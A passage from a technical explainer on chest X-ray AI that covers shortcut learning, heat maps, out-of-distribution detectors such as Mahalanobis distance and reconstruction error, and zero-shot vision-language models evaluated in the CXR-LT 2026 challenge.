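The Google model had no COVID-19 labels, so it can't have learned to associate a particular hospital's image style with COVID-19, which is an advantage of testing on unseen diseases. The Chicago images also came from patients with and without COVID-19 at the same hospitals in the same month. An AUC of 0.68 from such a test is more informative about a model than an AUC of 0.99 from a detector that could tell which source an image came from.

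But the model did learn from the labels "normal" and "abnormal", which can also have shortcuts. The normal labels came from stock reports, and some hospitals may have used these more than others. If so, a hospital's image style would have helped predict the label. It is hard to judge how likely this is, because the study's description of the training set doesn't give the share of abnormal images at each hospital. Random changes to contrast during training should have made contrast less useful as a clue, but none of the listed changes altered sharpness.

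The view could be another shortcut, since staff often take AP images at the bedside of patients who can't stand. In their preprint, Nabulsi and colleagues list 47,385 AP and 202,681 PA images in the training set. If 60% of the AP images were abnormal, about 26% of the PA images would have to be abnormal to match the published total, and a network that recognised only the view would have an AUC of 0.62 on the training data. This shortcut would be weak, but it could still affect a score.

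All the COVID-19 test images were AP views, and all the images in the other four test sets were PA. Each published AUC compares images within one set, so the view can't have raised any of them. It could still have raised every score in Chicago. The researchers chose the COVID-19 thresholds on 200 Chicago images, which would have hidden such a shift. (The preprint lists those images as PA and the 200 for TB as AP, probably because someone swapped the two columns.) The published tests can't rule out that a hospital might get many more false alarms if it applied a threshold from PA images to bedside X-rays.

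Tubes, electrodes and awkward positioning are harder to rule out, because they vary between patients in the same hospital. Most training images that showed a breathing tube were probably labelled abnormal. If the COVID-19 patients in Chicago had more such equipment than the other patients, the model could have ranked them higher without detecting anything in their lungs. This might explain part of the difference between its AUC of 0.68 and the 0.61 expected from abnormality alone. The explanation is much less plausible for the TB results, because those images came from outpatient clinics and a screening programme, where few patients would have had tubes.

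As with chest drains, a model that relied on tubes would do worst on patients who had not yet been treated. Researchers could check for this by taking X-rays that radiologists call normal and comparing the model's scores for patients with and without tubes. This requires accurate tube labels. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found drains in three of five ChestX-ray14 images that software had labelled as having none. They were studying MedCLIP, a network pretrained on X-rays and reports. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an earlier network.

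### What heat maps can settle

If a heat map, such as the Grad-CAM outlines in the Google study, highlights a marker or a tube, there is good reason to suspect a shortcut.

A few reassuring maps are much weaker evidence. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from X-rays that a network had classified correctly, and 9% visibly highlighted something irrelevant in the image. At that rate, a random sample of 12 maps would include no such case about a third of the time, and published examples are rarely chosen at random. Janizek made a similar point about the COVID-19 detectors, which could seem to work well on a handful of X-rays and had problems that became apparent only over many.

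Even a thousand maps wouldn't show what a network responded to, because each map shows only where it responded. Contrast and sharpness affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image, so a network that relied on them could produce a map centred on the lungs, just like a network that had found an opacity. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) warns that a plausible location doesn't establish that a model relies on clinically meaningful features. In one of Google's own examples, the map outlined an abnormality, but the model called the X-ray normal because the score was below the threshold.

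Heat maps can still increase experts' trust in a model. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, a study of blood-cell images, experts reported more trust in 87% of evaluations after seeing the model's maps. The study also cautions that agreement between the maps and experts doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

Editing an image gives stronger evidence because it tests whether a feature changes the score. The marker swaps tested this for the COVID-19 detectors. For the Google model, researchers could digitally add a breathing tube to a few hundred normal X-rays, or blur them slightly, and measure how much the scores change.

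## How a system can flag an X-ray as unfamiliar

If the Google model gives an X-ray a score of 0.9, the image probably has something in common with the abnormal images in its training data. The score doesn't show whether the disease is new. A patient with COVID-19 and a patient with ordinary pneumonia could both get 0.9, and a doctor couldn't tell them apart from the score. Recognising a new disease requires measuring how far an image differs from the training data. Researchers call software that does this an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

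An image can be abnormal without being unfamiliar, or unfamiliar without being abnormal:

| | Resembles the training images | Differs from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy chest | Ordinary normal X-ray | Normal X-ray stored with black and white reversed |
| Diseased chest | Bacterial pneumonia, and perhaps COVID-19 | Disease with a sign that no training image showed |

The reversed image is one of the false alarms from the Google model's TB tests. COVID-19 is hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar because it was a new disease with familiar X-ray findings.

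Tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors don't always distinguish detecting disease from recognizing a new disease. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses six collections of medical images, one of them of COVID-19, and counts any class left out of training as "near-OOD". If a collection has only healthy and diseased images, the detector only has to tell one from the other. It could do that perfectly without being able to tell a new disease from a known one.

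### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Most OOD detectors turn an image into a single number and flag the image if that number is above a threshold. Suppose a network sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". It first converts the image into a list of internal measurements, or features, *z*. From these it calculates a raw score called a logit, *f<sub>c</sub>*, for each class *c*, and then it converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

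$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

The table uses invented numbers to compare four common scores for a chest X-ray and a knee X-ray. The logits are 5 and 0 for the chest, and 2 and −3 for the knee. A higher score means a less familiar image.

| Score | Calculated from | Formula | Chest | Knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Probabilities | $1 - \max_c p_c$ | 0.007 | 0.007 |
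| Energy | Logits | $-\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$ | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | Features | $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$ | 1.1 | 20 |
| Reconstruction error | Pixels | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2$ | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

The highest class probability can't distinguish the two images because it depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 5 for both. The network has to divide 100% between "normal" and "pneumonia", even if the image shows neither. The score also flags familiar but difficult images, such as one with a faint opacity that splits the probability evenly.

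Energy depends on the size of the logits. The knee X-ray produces smaller logits than the chest X-ray, so it gets a higher energy. But an unfamiliar image can also produce large logits. If a new virus causes opacities like those of pneumonia, the pneumonia logit will probably be large and the image will look familiar.

Neither score would help with the Google model, which has a single output. Any formula that uses only that output gives the same result for two X-rays that both get 0.9, even if only one of them is unfamiliar. An OOD detector for this model would need either access to its features or a separate network.

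The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the training average, μ, taking into account how much each feature varies and which features vary together, as recorded in the matrix Σ. In the example, two features each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The chest image has the values 1 and 1, and the knee image has 1 and −1. Both are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but the knee has a much larger Mahalanobis distance because the two features usually rise and fall together in the training images, which makes its combination very unusual. The method fails if the features don't capture what is new about an image. CheXseen's penultimate-layer result suggests that features carry some information about unlisted diseases, though this signal may be small compared with the ordinary differences between patients.

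Reconstruction error requires a second network, usually an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. It learns from healthy X-rays, so it should rebuild healthy lungs well and diseased lungs badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels *x<sub>i</sub>* and the rebuilt pixels *r<sub>i</sub>*. In the example, the rebuilt chest is off by 0.05 per pixel and the rebuilt knee by 0.2.

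An autoencoder can miss a disease because it reconstructs the diseased area too well or because that area is small. Suppose an opacity covers 1% of the image and the autoencoder is off by 0.4 there. That adds only 0.0016 to the average squared error, less than the 0.0025 from ordinary blurring. In *KLIP*, Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found the same kind of dilution in CT scans with a different score, which measures how strongly a scan pulls a generative model away from the healthy images it learned. The whole-image score did not separate healthy scans from scans with a small artificial star added. Scores for small blocks separated them much better, though with some overlap.

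All four scores also share a limit. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues proved in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) that for almost any single-number score, different kinds of unfamiliar data can produce exactly the same spread of scores. In their experiments on everyday photographs, standard detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well but were much worse at identifying the kind of unfamiliar image. A distance of 20 could therefore come from a knee, a child's chest or a new disease.

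### The knee study

Hospitals sometimes send a chest model an X-ray of the wrong body part, for instance when someone mislabels a file. *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens then. Two of the study's three test collections contain only arms and hands. An earlier version was titled *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022).

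The researchers trained CheXNet, a widely used design, on ChestX-ray14 and gave it 3,860 X-rays from each collection. The model classified every one as a chest with lung disease. They report an AUC of 0.5 for its ability to reject these images, but it had no way to reject any, and a system that accepts every image gets 0.5 by definition. The results for MaxLogit and MaxEnergy show that the network's outputs did contain some useful information. MaxLogit uses the largest logit, and MaxEnergy is a version of energy for networks that can report several diseases at once.

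| Detector | Various body parts | Arms | Children's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| MaxEnergy | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| In-distribution voting, trained with photographs | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| In-distribution voting, trained with photographs and X-rays | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In-distribution voting is the researchers' own method. They gave the network 15 outputs, one for each of 14 findings and one for "no finding", and added about 3,000 images that weren't chest X-rays to the training data. For those images, the correct answer was 0 on every output. The system accepts an image as a chest X-ray if at least one output exceeds the threshold set for that output, and rejects it otherwise. The "no finding" output is necessary because without it, the correct answer for both a healthy chest and a knee would be 0 on every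 output.

The extra images didn't noticeably harm the network's ability to identify chest findings. Its average AUC was 0.833 with the mixture of photographs and X-rays, compared with 0.830 for the original network. Adding about 218,000 photographs, nearly three times the number of chest X-rays, reduced the average to 0.802.

The choice of extra images mattered more than their number. A network trained with about 8,000 children's hands rejected other hands perfectly, but its AUC on the varied body parts was only 0.71. The near-perfect result in the first column also comes from a network that trained on other images from the same collection. The results for arms and hands are better evidence, since that network trained on neither of those collections.

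Wollek and colleagues did not test the method on unseen lung diseases, and its design makes it unlikely to flag them. If a patient has a disease outside the 14 findings, the image still looks like a chest X-ray, so the network will probably give a high score to a similar finding or to "no finding". Either high score is enough for the system to accept the image.

### Why a new lung disease is harder to catch

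A knee X-ray shows no ribs, heart or lungs, so it differs from a chest X-ray almost everywhere, but a new lung disease may change only a few per cent of the image. Healthy chests also differ from each other in size, age, posture and exposure, and an OOD detector has no information that marks these differences as irrelevant. The Google model has an advantage because it learned from labels which differences tend to mean disease.

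Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, compared the two situations on chest X-rays. They treated normal X-rays and pneumonia as familiar and tested detectors on three kinds of unfamiliar image. The detectors used features from two networks, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, pretrained on medical images and text. These are the results for the Mahalanobis distance, with the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images:

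| Unfamiliar images | AUC, UniMedCLIP | False alarms | AUC, BioMedCLIP | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other chest findings | 0.62 | 87% | 0.53 | 95% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 1.00 | 0% | 0.96 | 20% |
| Everyday photographs | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

Detecting other findings with BioMedCLIP was barely better than guessing. Islam and colleagues' own method also compares each image with written descriptions of the familiar classes, but it raised the best AUC for other findings only to 0.66, with 85% false alarms.

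If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.62 means that unseen findings raise the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations. The average AUC of 0.98 for the Mahalanobis distance in the knee study corresponds to about 3 standard deviations. The networks and images differ, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much weaker the signal from a disease is than the signal in the knee study.

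Other findings may also be harder to flag here because those images and the familiar ones both come from ChestX-ray14, so the detector can't rely much on differences in image style between hospitals. If the children's X-rays came from a different hospital, some of the near-perfect result could come from the scanner rather than the child. The researchers fitted the detector without the other findings, but the pretrained networks may already have been trained on images that show them.

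### Detectors tested on COVID-19

In 2020, a few groups tried to detect COVID-19 without training on it. Khan, Khoshbakhtian and Ashraf (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Approach to Identify Early Cases in a Pandemic*, trained an autoencoder on X-rays from the public COVIDx collection. It reduced the 50,176 pixels of each image to 128 numbers and rebuilt the image from those. The collection had 8,851 healthy X-rays, 6,052 with other pneumonia and 498 with COVID-19. The researchers trained three versions, each time testing COVID-19 against new images of the kind used in training:

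| Training images | AUC for COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.765 |
| Healthy and other pneumonia | 0.690 |
| Other pneumonia only | 0.678 |

The 0.765 measures abnormality, since everyone in the comparison group was healthy. The 0.678 comes closer to measuring novelty, because everyone in that test was ill and only the COVID-19 patients had a disease new to the model. Khan and colleagues think the lower figures arose because COVID-19 resembles other pneumonia, and they still consider 0.678 reasonable.

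That may be too generous. Zhang and colleagues found that the COVID-19 images in COVIDx differ from the others in sharpness. An autoencoder tends to rebuild blurry images more accurately than sharp ones, so some or all of the 0.678 could come from differences in image style. Leaving COVID-19 out of the training data doesn't prevent this, since the style of the COVID-19 images would be new too.

*Viral Pneumonia Screening on Chest X-Rays Using Confidence-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports a higher AUC, 0.836. The researchers trained their network on 5,977 X-rays of viral pneumonia, none of it COVID-19, and 37,393 from people who were healthy or had other types of pneumonia. One part of the network produces an anomaly score, and another estimates how confident the network is. The system flags an X-ray if the anomaly score is high or the confidence is low.

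The researchers then tested the system, without adjusting it, on 106 COVID-19 patients and 107 normal controls. It flagged 76 of the patients, a sensitivity of 72%. It also flagged 28 of the controls, based on the 74% specificity given in an earlier version of the paper, *Viral Pneumonia Screening on Chest X-ray Images* (2020).

Despite its name, this anomaly detector measures more than unfamiliarity. It learned from thousands of viral pneumonia cases and treats them all as one anomalous class, so a flag suggests that an X-ray resembles viral pneumonia. A patient with influenza could get the same flag. The approach is close to Google's, but with a narrower abnormal class.

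The AUC of 0.836 also doesn't show that this system is better than the Google model, because this system was tested against normal controls, while many of the Chicago patients without COVID-19 were not normal. Neither study tested whether a system could distinguish COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia in patients at the same hospital, as it would need to do to recognise a new disease.

### Results depend on the shift and the task

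No single score works best everywhere. The clearest comparisons come from other kinds of medical imaging, so the numbers may not carry over to chest X-rays. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, trained networks on some classes of image and tested whether detectors could flag the classes they had left out:

| Images | Highest class probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
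|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Endoscopy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Tissue slides | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

On tissue slides, the choice of score made little difference. On retinal scans, where the classes left out were two eye diseases, the highest class probability was almost useless, but the Mahalanobis distance worked well. Its result was far better than the 0.62 for other findings on chest X-rays, possibly because a retinal scan shows thin layers of tissue in cross-section, while on a chest X-ray the ribs and heart overlap the lungs.

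A score that detects one type of shift can rank images backwards under another. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) tested one such score, the highest class probability, on photographs of the retina. Its AUC was 0.76 for everyday photographs, 0.54 for unseen eye diseases and 0.42 for images from a camera with a much wider view. An AUC below 0.5 means the wide-view images tended to score as more familiar than the familiar ones.

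Das and colleagues improved all three results by adding a distance that updates as new patients arrive. Their system keeps a running average of the features of recent images that the network classified with at least 70% confidence, and compares each new image with that average. For the wide-view images, the AUC rose to 0.66. In an outbreak, however, the updating could make a new disease harder to flag. If the network confidently labelled the first COVID-19 X-rays as pneumonia, their features would enter the average for pneumonia, and later cases would look more familiar. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that compare images with stored examples, describes a similar problem: when a method takes its "normal" reference from the test image, abnormal tissue can end up in that reference. Only 4 of the survey's 101 main studies explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs.

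The task a network is trained on also affects what it can flag. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained 160 networks on fetal ultrasound images. Some learned the clinically useful task of identifying the part of the fetus in view, and others learned to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. The scanner networks were the best at flagging images from other hospitals. At flagging views of other anatomy, the networks trained on the clinical task were best by far on one dataset and slightly behind the scanner networks on the other.

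Wong and colleagues then excluded the images with the highest uncertainty and measured the clinical network's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was generally higher when the uncertainty came from a network trained on the clinical task than when it came from a scanner network, even though the scanner networks were better OOD detectors. Images from a new scanner aren't always harder to classify than familiar-looking ones.

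Chest X-ray studies provide some evidence of this too. Halimi and colleagues checked whether a classifier performed differently on images that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors had flagged. For two established detectors, its AUC on flagged images differed from its overall AUC by only 0.077 and 0.053 on average. For their own grouping by coarse and fine detail, the average difference was 0.103. These averages ignore whether the AUC rose or fell, so they could include some groups on which the classifier did better than usual.

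### What to do with a flagged image

The right response depends on why the image is unfamiliar. A knee X-ray mislabelled as a chest X-ray should go back to whoever filed it, and software can correct an image whose black and white are reversed. A child's X-ray needs a radiologist or a model designed for children. If the chest itself looks strange, a radiologist should read the X-ray without relying on the model's answer. A detector that produces only one number can't sort images into these groups, so a person has to look at each flagged image, at least briefly.

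Das and colleagues suggest doing part of the sorting with two scores, the network's confidence and the image's distance from the stored averages. If both are high, the image has probably changed in appearance, and they propose retaking it. Their method sorted retinal photographs into three types of shift with an F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Retaking a retinal photograph is harmless, but another chest X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so someone should first check that the problem is the image and not the patient.

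A flag also shouldn't cancel the abnormality score. If a hospital filtered out unfamiliar images before the Google model scored them, an X-ray showing an unusual and dangerous disease could be set aside with technical errors. An X-ray that is both unfamiliar and abnormal should reach a radiologist quickly. One that is unfamiliar but has a low abnormality score shouldn't be cleared automatically, because the low score may be unreliable.

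False alarms limit how far a hospital can follow these rules. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 10 of which show a new kind of finding, and uses the Mahalanobis detector with UniMedCLIP from Islam and colleagues' test. At the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar findings, the detector flags 9 or 10 of those X-rays and about 858 of the other 990. A flagged X-ray has a 1.1% chance of showing the new finding, compared with 1.0% for all 1,000. Radiologists would have almost as many images to read as before and would probably soon ignore the flags.

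The hospital could raise the threshold so that only 5% of familiar images cause an alarm. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector would then catch only about 11% of the new findings, or about one of the 10 patients, and raise about 50 false alarms. It could still be worth running to catch X-rays of knees and children, which it separates from familiar images much more cleanly. The abnormality score would probably catch more of the patients with a new lung disease if the disease causes findings like those in the training data, but a doctor would still have to work out that the disease was new.

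## How models name findings they have no labels for

An OOD detector can flag an unusual X-ray, but its score doesn't identify what is unusual about it. Vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, can name a finding without any labelled examples of it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. The user types in the finding's name or a description, and the model scores how well each X-ray matches the text.

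### From reports to scores

A vision-language model has two networks. The image encoder turns an X-ray into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. The model compares the image vector *v* with the text vector *t* by their cosine similarity,

$$s(v, t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

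At each training step, the program takes a batch of X-rays with their reports and computes the similarity of every X-ray to every report. If *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of X-ray *i* to report *j*, the loss for X-ray *i* is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. The loss falls as the X-ray moves closer to its own report and away from the others. A matching term does the same for each report. Nobody has to label the images, because the reports already describe them. The procedure has a flaw, though, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MedCLIP*, point out. Two patients in a batch may have the same findings, and training then pushes an X-ray away from a report that describes it correctly. Their model, MedCLIP, reduces the problem by taking into account which findings each image and text have in common.

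The approach for chest X-rays largely goes back to CheXzero, which Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) presented in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. They cite two earlier zero-shot methods, but one worked only on X-rays showing a single disease and the other needed some labels in training. They trained CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR, which contains 377,110 X-rays with reports from a Boston hospital.

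CheXzero scores a finding by comparing the X-ray with two prompts, such as "scoliosis" and "no scoliosis". It converts the two similarities, *s*<sub>+</sub> and *s*<sub>−</sub>, into a score:

$$p = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}}.$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. "Scoliosis" is (0.8, 0.6) and "no scoliosis" is (0, 1). Patient A's X-ray is (0.6, 0.8) and patient B's is (0.28, 0.96). All four vectors have length 1, so the similarity between any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

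| | Similarity to "scoliosis" | Similarity to "no scoliosis" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Patient B | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

The model ranks patient A higher, but its scores are not useful as probabilities. If the developers multiplied every similarity by 10 before converting them to scores, the scores would become 0.83 and 0.17 without changing the ranking. The developers still need labelled cases to choose a threshold.

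On Stanford's CheXpert test set, CheXzero had an average AUC of 0.889 across five common findings, compared with 0.931 for the best model trained on labels. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, CheXzero's AUC was at least 0.90 for 6 of 57 findings and below 0.70 for 19. For pneumothorax it was 0.77, while a model trained on PadChest's labels reached 0.87.

These results did depend on some labels. Tiu and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose which versions of the network to keep and to set the thresholds, and those labels covered the same five findings as the main test. They also acknowledge that the method can't be expected to detect a disease that the reports never mention, and that it may fail if the reports describe a condition in different words from the prompt.

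The image vectors also encode information other than disease. A version of CheXzero trained on full reports could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.94 and distinguish front-to-back from back-to-front views with an AUC of 0.80. Learning from reports therefore doesn't remove the features that COVID-19 detectors used as shortcuts.

### The CXR-LT 2026 challenge

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* describes a competition that tested whether such models can recognise findings they had no labels for. Teams received 142,928 PadChest X-rays with labels for 30 classes, including "normal". The organisers withheld the labels for six others: adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), bulla (a large air pocket in the lung), goiter (an enlarged thyroid), infarction (tissue that has died for lack of blood), osteopenia (low bone density) and scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine). The tests used 1,400 X-rays for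 the 30 known classes and 384 for the other six, with labels based on radiologists' annotations.

The best mean average precision (mAP) was 0.585 on the known classes and 0.432 on the withheld ones. To compute mAP, the organisers rank all the test X-rays by their score for one finding. At each X-ray that shows the finding, they calculate the precision, which is the share of X-rays from the top of the ranking down to that one that show it. The average of those values is the finding's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all findings, so rare and common ones count equally. If two of four X-rays show a goiter and the model ranks them first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83.

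Unlike AUC, average precision depends on how common the finding is. Suppose a model ranks the only X-ray with a goiter above 90% of the others. If there are 10 others, that X-ray ranks second and the average precision is 1/2. If there are 100 others, it ranks eleventh and the average precision is 1/11. The AUC is 0.90 in both cases.

Ranking X-rays at random gives a mean average precision (mAP) roughly equal to the share of X-rays that show the finding, and that share was much higher for the withheld findings. The leaderboards in Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, include several teams with an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Their mAP was about 0.058 on the known findings and 0.169 on the withheld ones. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the winning results are about 0.56 on the known findings and 0.32 on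 the withheld ones, so the raw mAP figures understate the gap between the two groups.

The winning team also used a different system for each task, according to its paper, *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026). It trained a conventional image classifier on the labels for the known classes and used WhyXrayCLIP for the withheld findings. Dong and colleagues took the team's success on both tasks as a sign of a strong vision-language model behind the results, but only WhyXrayCLIP matched images to text. The drop from 0.585 to 0.432 therefore doesn't measure how much one model loses without labels.

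AUC gives a somewhat fairer comparison, 0.926 against 0.807, though the two test sets contained different patients. The known-class figure is also less reliable than it looks. For hydropneumothorax, which is air and fluid around the lung, the winning team had an average precision of 1.000 and the runner-up 0.013, which suggests that very few test images showed it.

The average for the withheld findings covers very different results:

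| Withheld finding | Test X-rays showing it | Random ranking | Winning team | Second team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 273 | 0.71 | 0.878 | 0.737 |
| Bulla | 36 | 0.09 | 0.640 | 0.448 |
| Goiter | 36 | 0.09 | 0.617 | 0.178 |
| Adenopathy | 25 | 0.07 | 0.305 | 0.419 |
| Osteopenia | 14 | 0.04 | 0.127 | 0.069 |
| Infarction | 3 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

The most impressive results are for bulla and goiter, where the winning team scored about seven times as high as a random ranking. The scoliosis score is the highest, but a random ranking would have scored 0.71, and the second team barely exceeded that. The infarction score means little because it is based on three cases.

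Good ranking also didn't produce good yes-or-no answers. At the competition's fixed threshold of 0.5, the winning system caught on average only 10% of the X-rays showing each withheld finding, and its precision averaged 27%. The second team's system caught 49%, with a precision of 20%. The winner would have done better with a different threshold. The winning system was also sensitive to small changes in the image. When the organisers resized and shifted the X-rays by 10% and added noise to about half of them, its mAP fell from 0.432 to 0.360.

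### A test with no healthy patients

The organisers selected every X-ray in the withheld-findings test because it showed at least one of the six findings, and 381 of the 384 showed exactly one. The task therefore resembles a multiple-choice question. A model only has to pick which of the six findings fits best, not whether the patient has anything wrong, and evidence against scoliosis is evidence for one of the others. The test can't measure how often the model would report a goiter in a healthy person.

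The previous competition, *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025), tested models on five withheld findings, using 78,946 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR that weren't selected for those findings. The best mAP was 0.129. The winning team's average precision was 0.205 for scoliosis and 0.013 for bulla, far below the 0.878 and 0.640 of 2026. Its AUC of 0.741, however, was fairly close to the 0.807 of 2026. The models, hospitals and some of the findings also differed, but the mix of patients probably explains most of the apparent progress in mAP.

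### How unseen the findings were

The organisers' paper describes the training restriction in two ways. Under the task description, teams train on the same X-rays as for the known classes, but without labels for the six withheld findings. The rules section is stricter and bans supervised training on any image that shows one of the six.

Removing a disease's labels from the training set is a different test from removing its images. CheXseen showed that removing labels made no difference but removing images lowered the AUC. Under the looser rule, which removes only the labels, an X-ray that shows only scoliosis stays in the training set with a 0 for all 30 classes, including "normal", so a network can learn from it that a curved spine is not normal. Under the stricter rule, the network never trains on that X-ray. But the competition's labels didn't mark which images to leave out, so a team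 would have had to find them some other way, such as through PadChest's public labels.

The ambiguity matters less for the winning team, which didn't train its zero-shot model, WhyXrayCLIP, on the competition's images. But the model had already learned from MIMIC-CXR X-rays and their reports, which is a bigger reason to doubt that the findings were "unseen". For the 2024 competition, Lin and colleagues used software to extract labels for adenopathy, bulla, infarction, osteopenia and scoliosis from the same collection of reports, after checking that each finding occurred often enough to test. The model had therefore almost certainly trained on X-rays of at least five of the six findings, paired with text that named them.

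The rules allowed teams to use medical vision-language models that had not been trained on labelled images of the six findings. But a phrase such as "moderate scoliosis" in the training text gives the network nearly as much information as a label would, so the findings were unseen only in the sense that nobody had turned such phrases into labels. COVID-19 was a stricter test for the Google model because its training images all predate the disease.

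The second-placed team's paper, also titled *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, describes a rehearsal in which the team hid six of the 30 known classes at a time, removed their X-rays, and trained CheXzero further on the other 24. The average mAP on the hidden classes was 0.319 before this extra training and 0.322 after it. A version that also penalised errors on the 24 known labels reached 0.339. Further training on known findings thus helped only slightly with the hidden ones, and the reports CheXzero was first trained on had probably mentioned many of those already.

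Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, far more than anyone is likely to label. Zero-shot classification could still help with rare findings that radiologists already know, because the model can use the reports directly. The competition provides some evidence for this use, but very little about diseases that are new to medicine.

### Why scores were higher on the external images

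Of the 384 test X-rays, 305 came from PadChest, the source of the competition's training images, and 79 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Models usually do worse on images from another hospital. Here, all three teams in the organisers' analysis had a higher mAP on the external images:

| Team | mAP, PadChest | mAP, NIH | AUC, PadChest | AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
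| Second | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| Third | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

Only the winning team's AUC rose on the NIH images. The other two teams ranked patients slightly worse there but still got a higher mAP, so the mix of findings must explain at least part of the increase. Scoliosis appeared in 80% of the PadChest images and 35% of the NIH images. Bulla rose from 5% to 27% and adenopathy from 3% to 19%, which makes a high average precision easier to reach for both findings. The PadChest images included no infarctions.

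The organisers mention this effect and also suggest that their selection process may have left the more obvious cases, because they screened reports for candidate images and kept only those that radiologists confirmed. Their records are some evidence against this. Two radiologists first read 159 candidates and agreed that 30 showed one of the findings. They disagreed on the other 49 images in the final set, and a third radiologist decided those. So in most of the external images, one of the first two readers had not seen a target finding.

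The organisers consider the comparison exploratory and caution against reading it as evidence that external images are easier or that models now transfer reliably between hospitals. With 79 images, only one showing osteopenia, a stronger conclusion would be hard to defend. They also consider generalisation to new disease concepts still limited. This is more cautious than their earlier overview, in which Dong and colleagues wrote that vision-language pretraining significantly reduces the usual drop in zero-shot performance.

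### Eight models in several countries

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets*, compared eight models on up to 37 findings. They used six public collections and three private ones from hospitals in China. Five of the models learned from images and text, and three were conventional networks trained on labels. The table gives average AUCs for six of them:

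| Model | Findings it could score | 11 findings shared by all models | Four findings, Chinese hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | 24 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| MedKLIP | 24 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DenseNet (labels only) | 17 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ResNet (labels only) | 17 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| CheXzero | 37 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 37 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.72 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that foundation models (large pretrained models adaptable to many tasks) outperform conventional ones. Their results support this for MAVL and MedKLIP, but MAVL's public version works only on a fixed list of 24 diseases. The models that accept any prompt did worse than the conventional networks on the shared findings. Their average AUC across all 37 findings was about 0.65, and it was close to 0.50 on some rare or vaguely defined ones, such as a flattened diaphragm or an enlarged hilum.

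MAVL, DenseNet and ResNet also had an advantage on the public PadChest collection, because they had been trained on it and Xu and colleagues used all of it for testing. The private Chinese images are a cleaner test, but they cover only pneumonia, pneumothorax, effusion and fracture, which are hardly new to any of the models.

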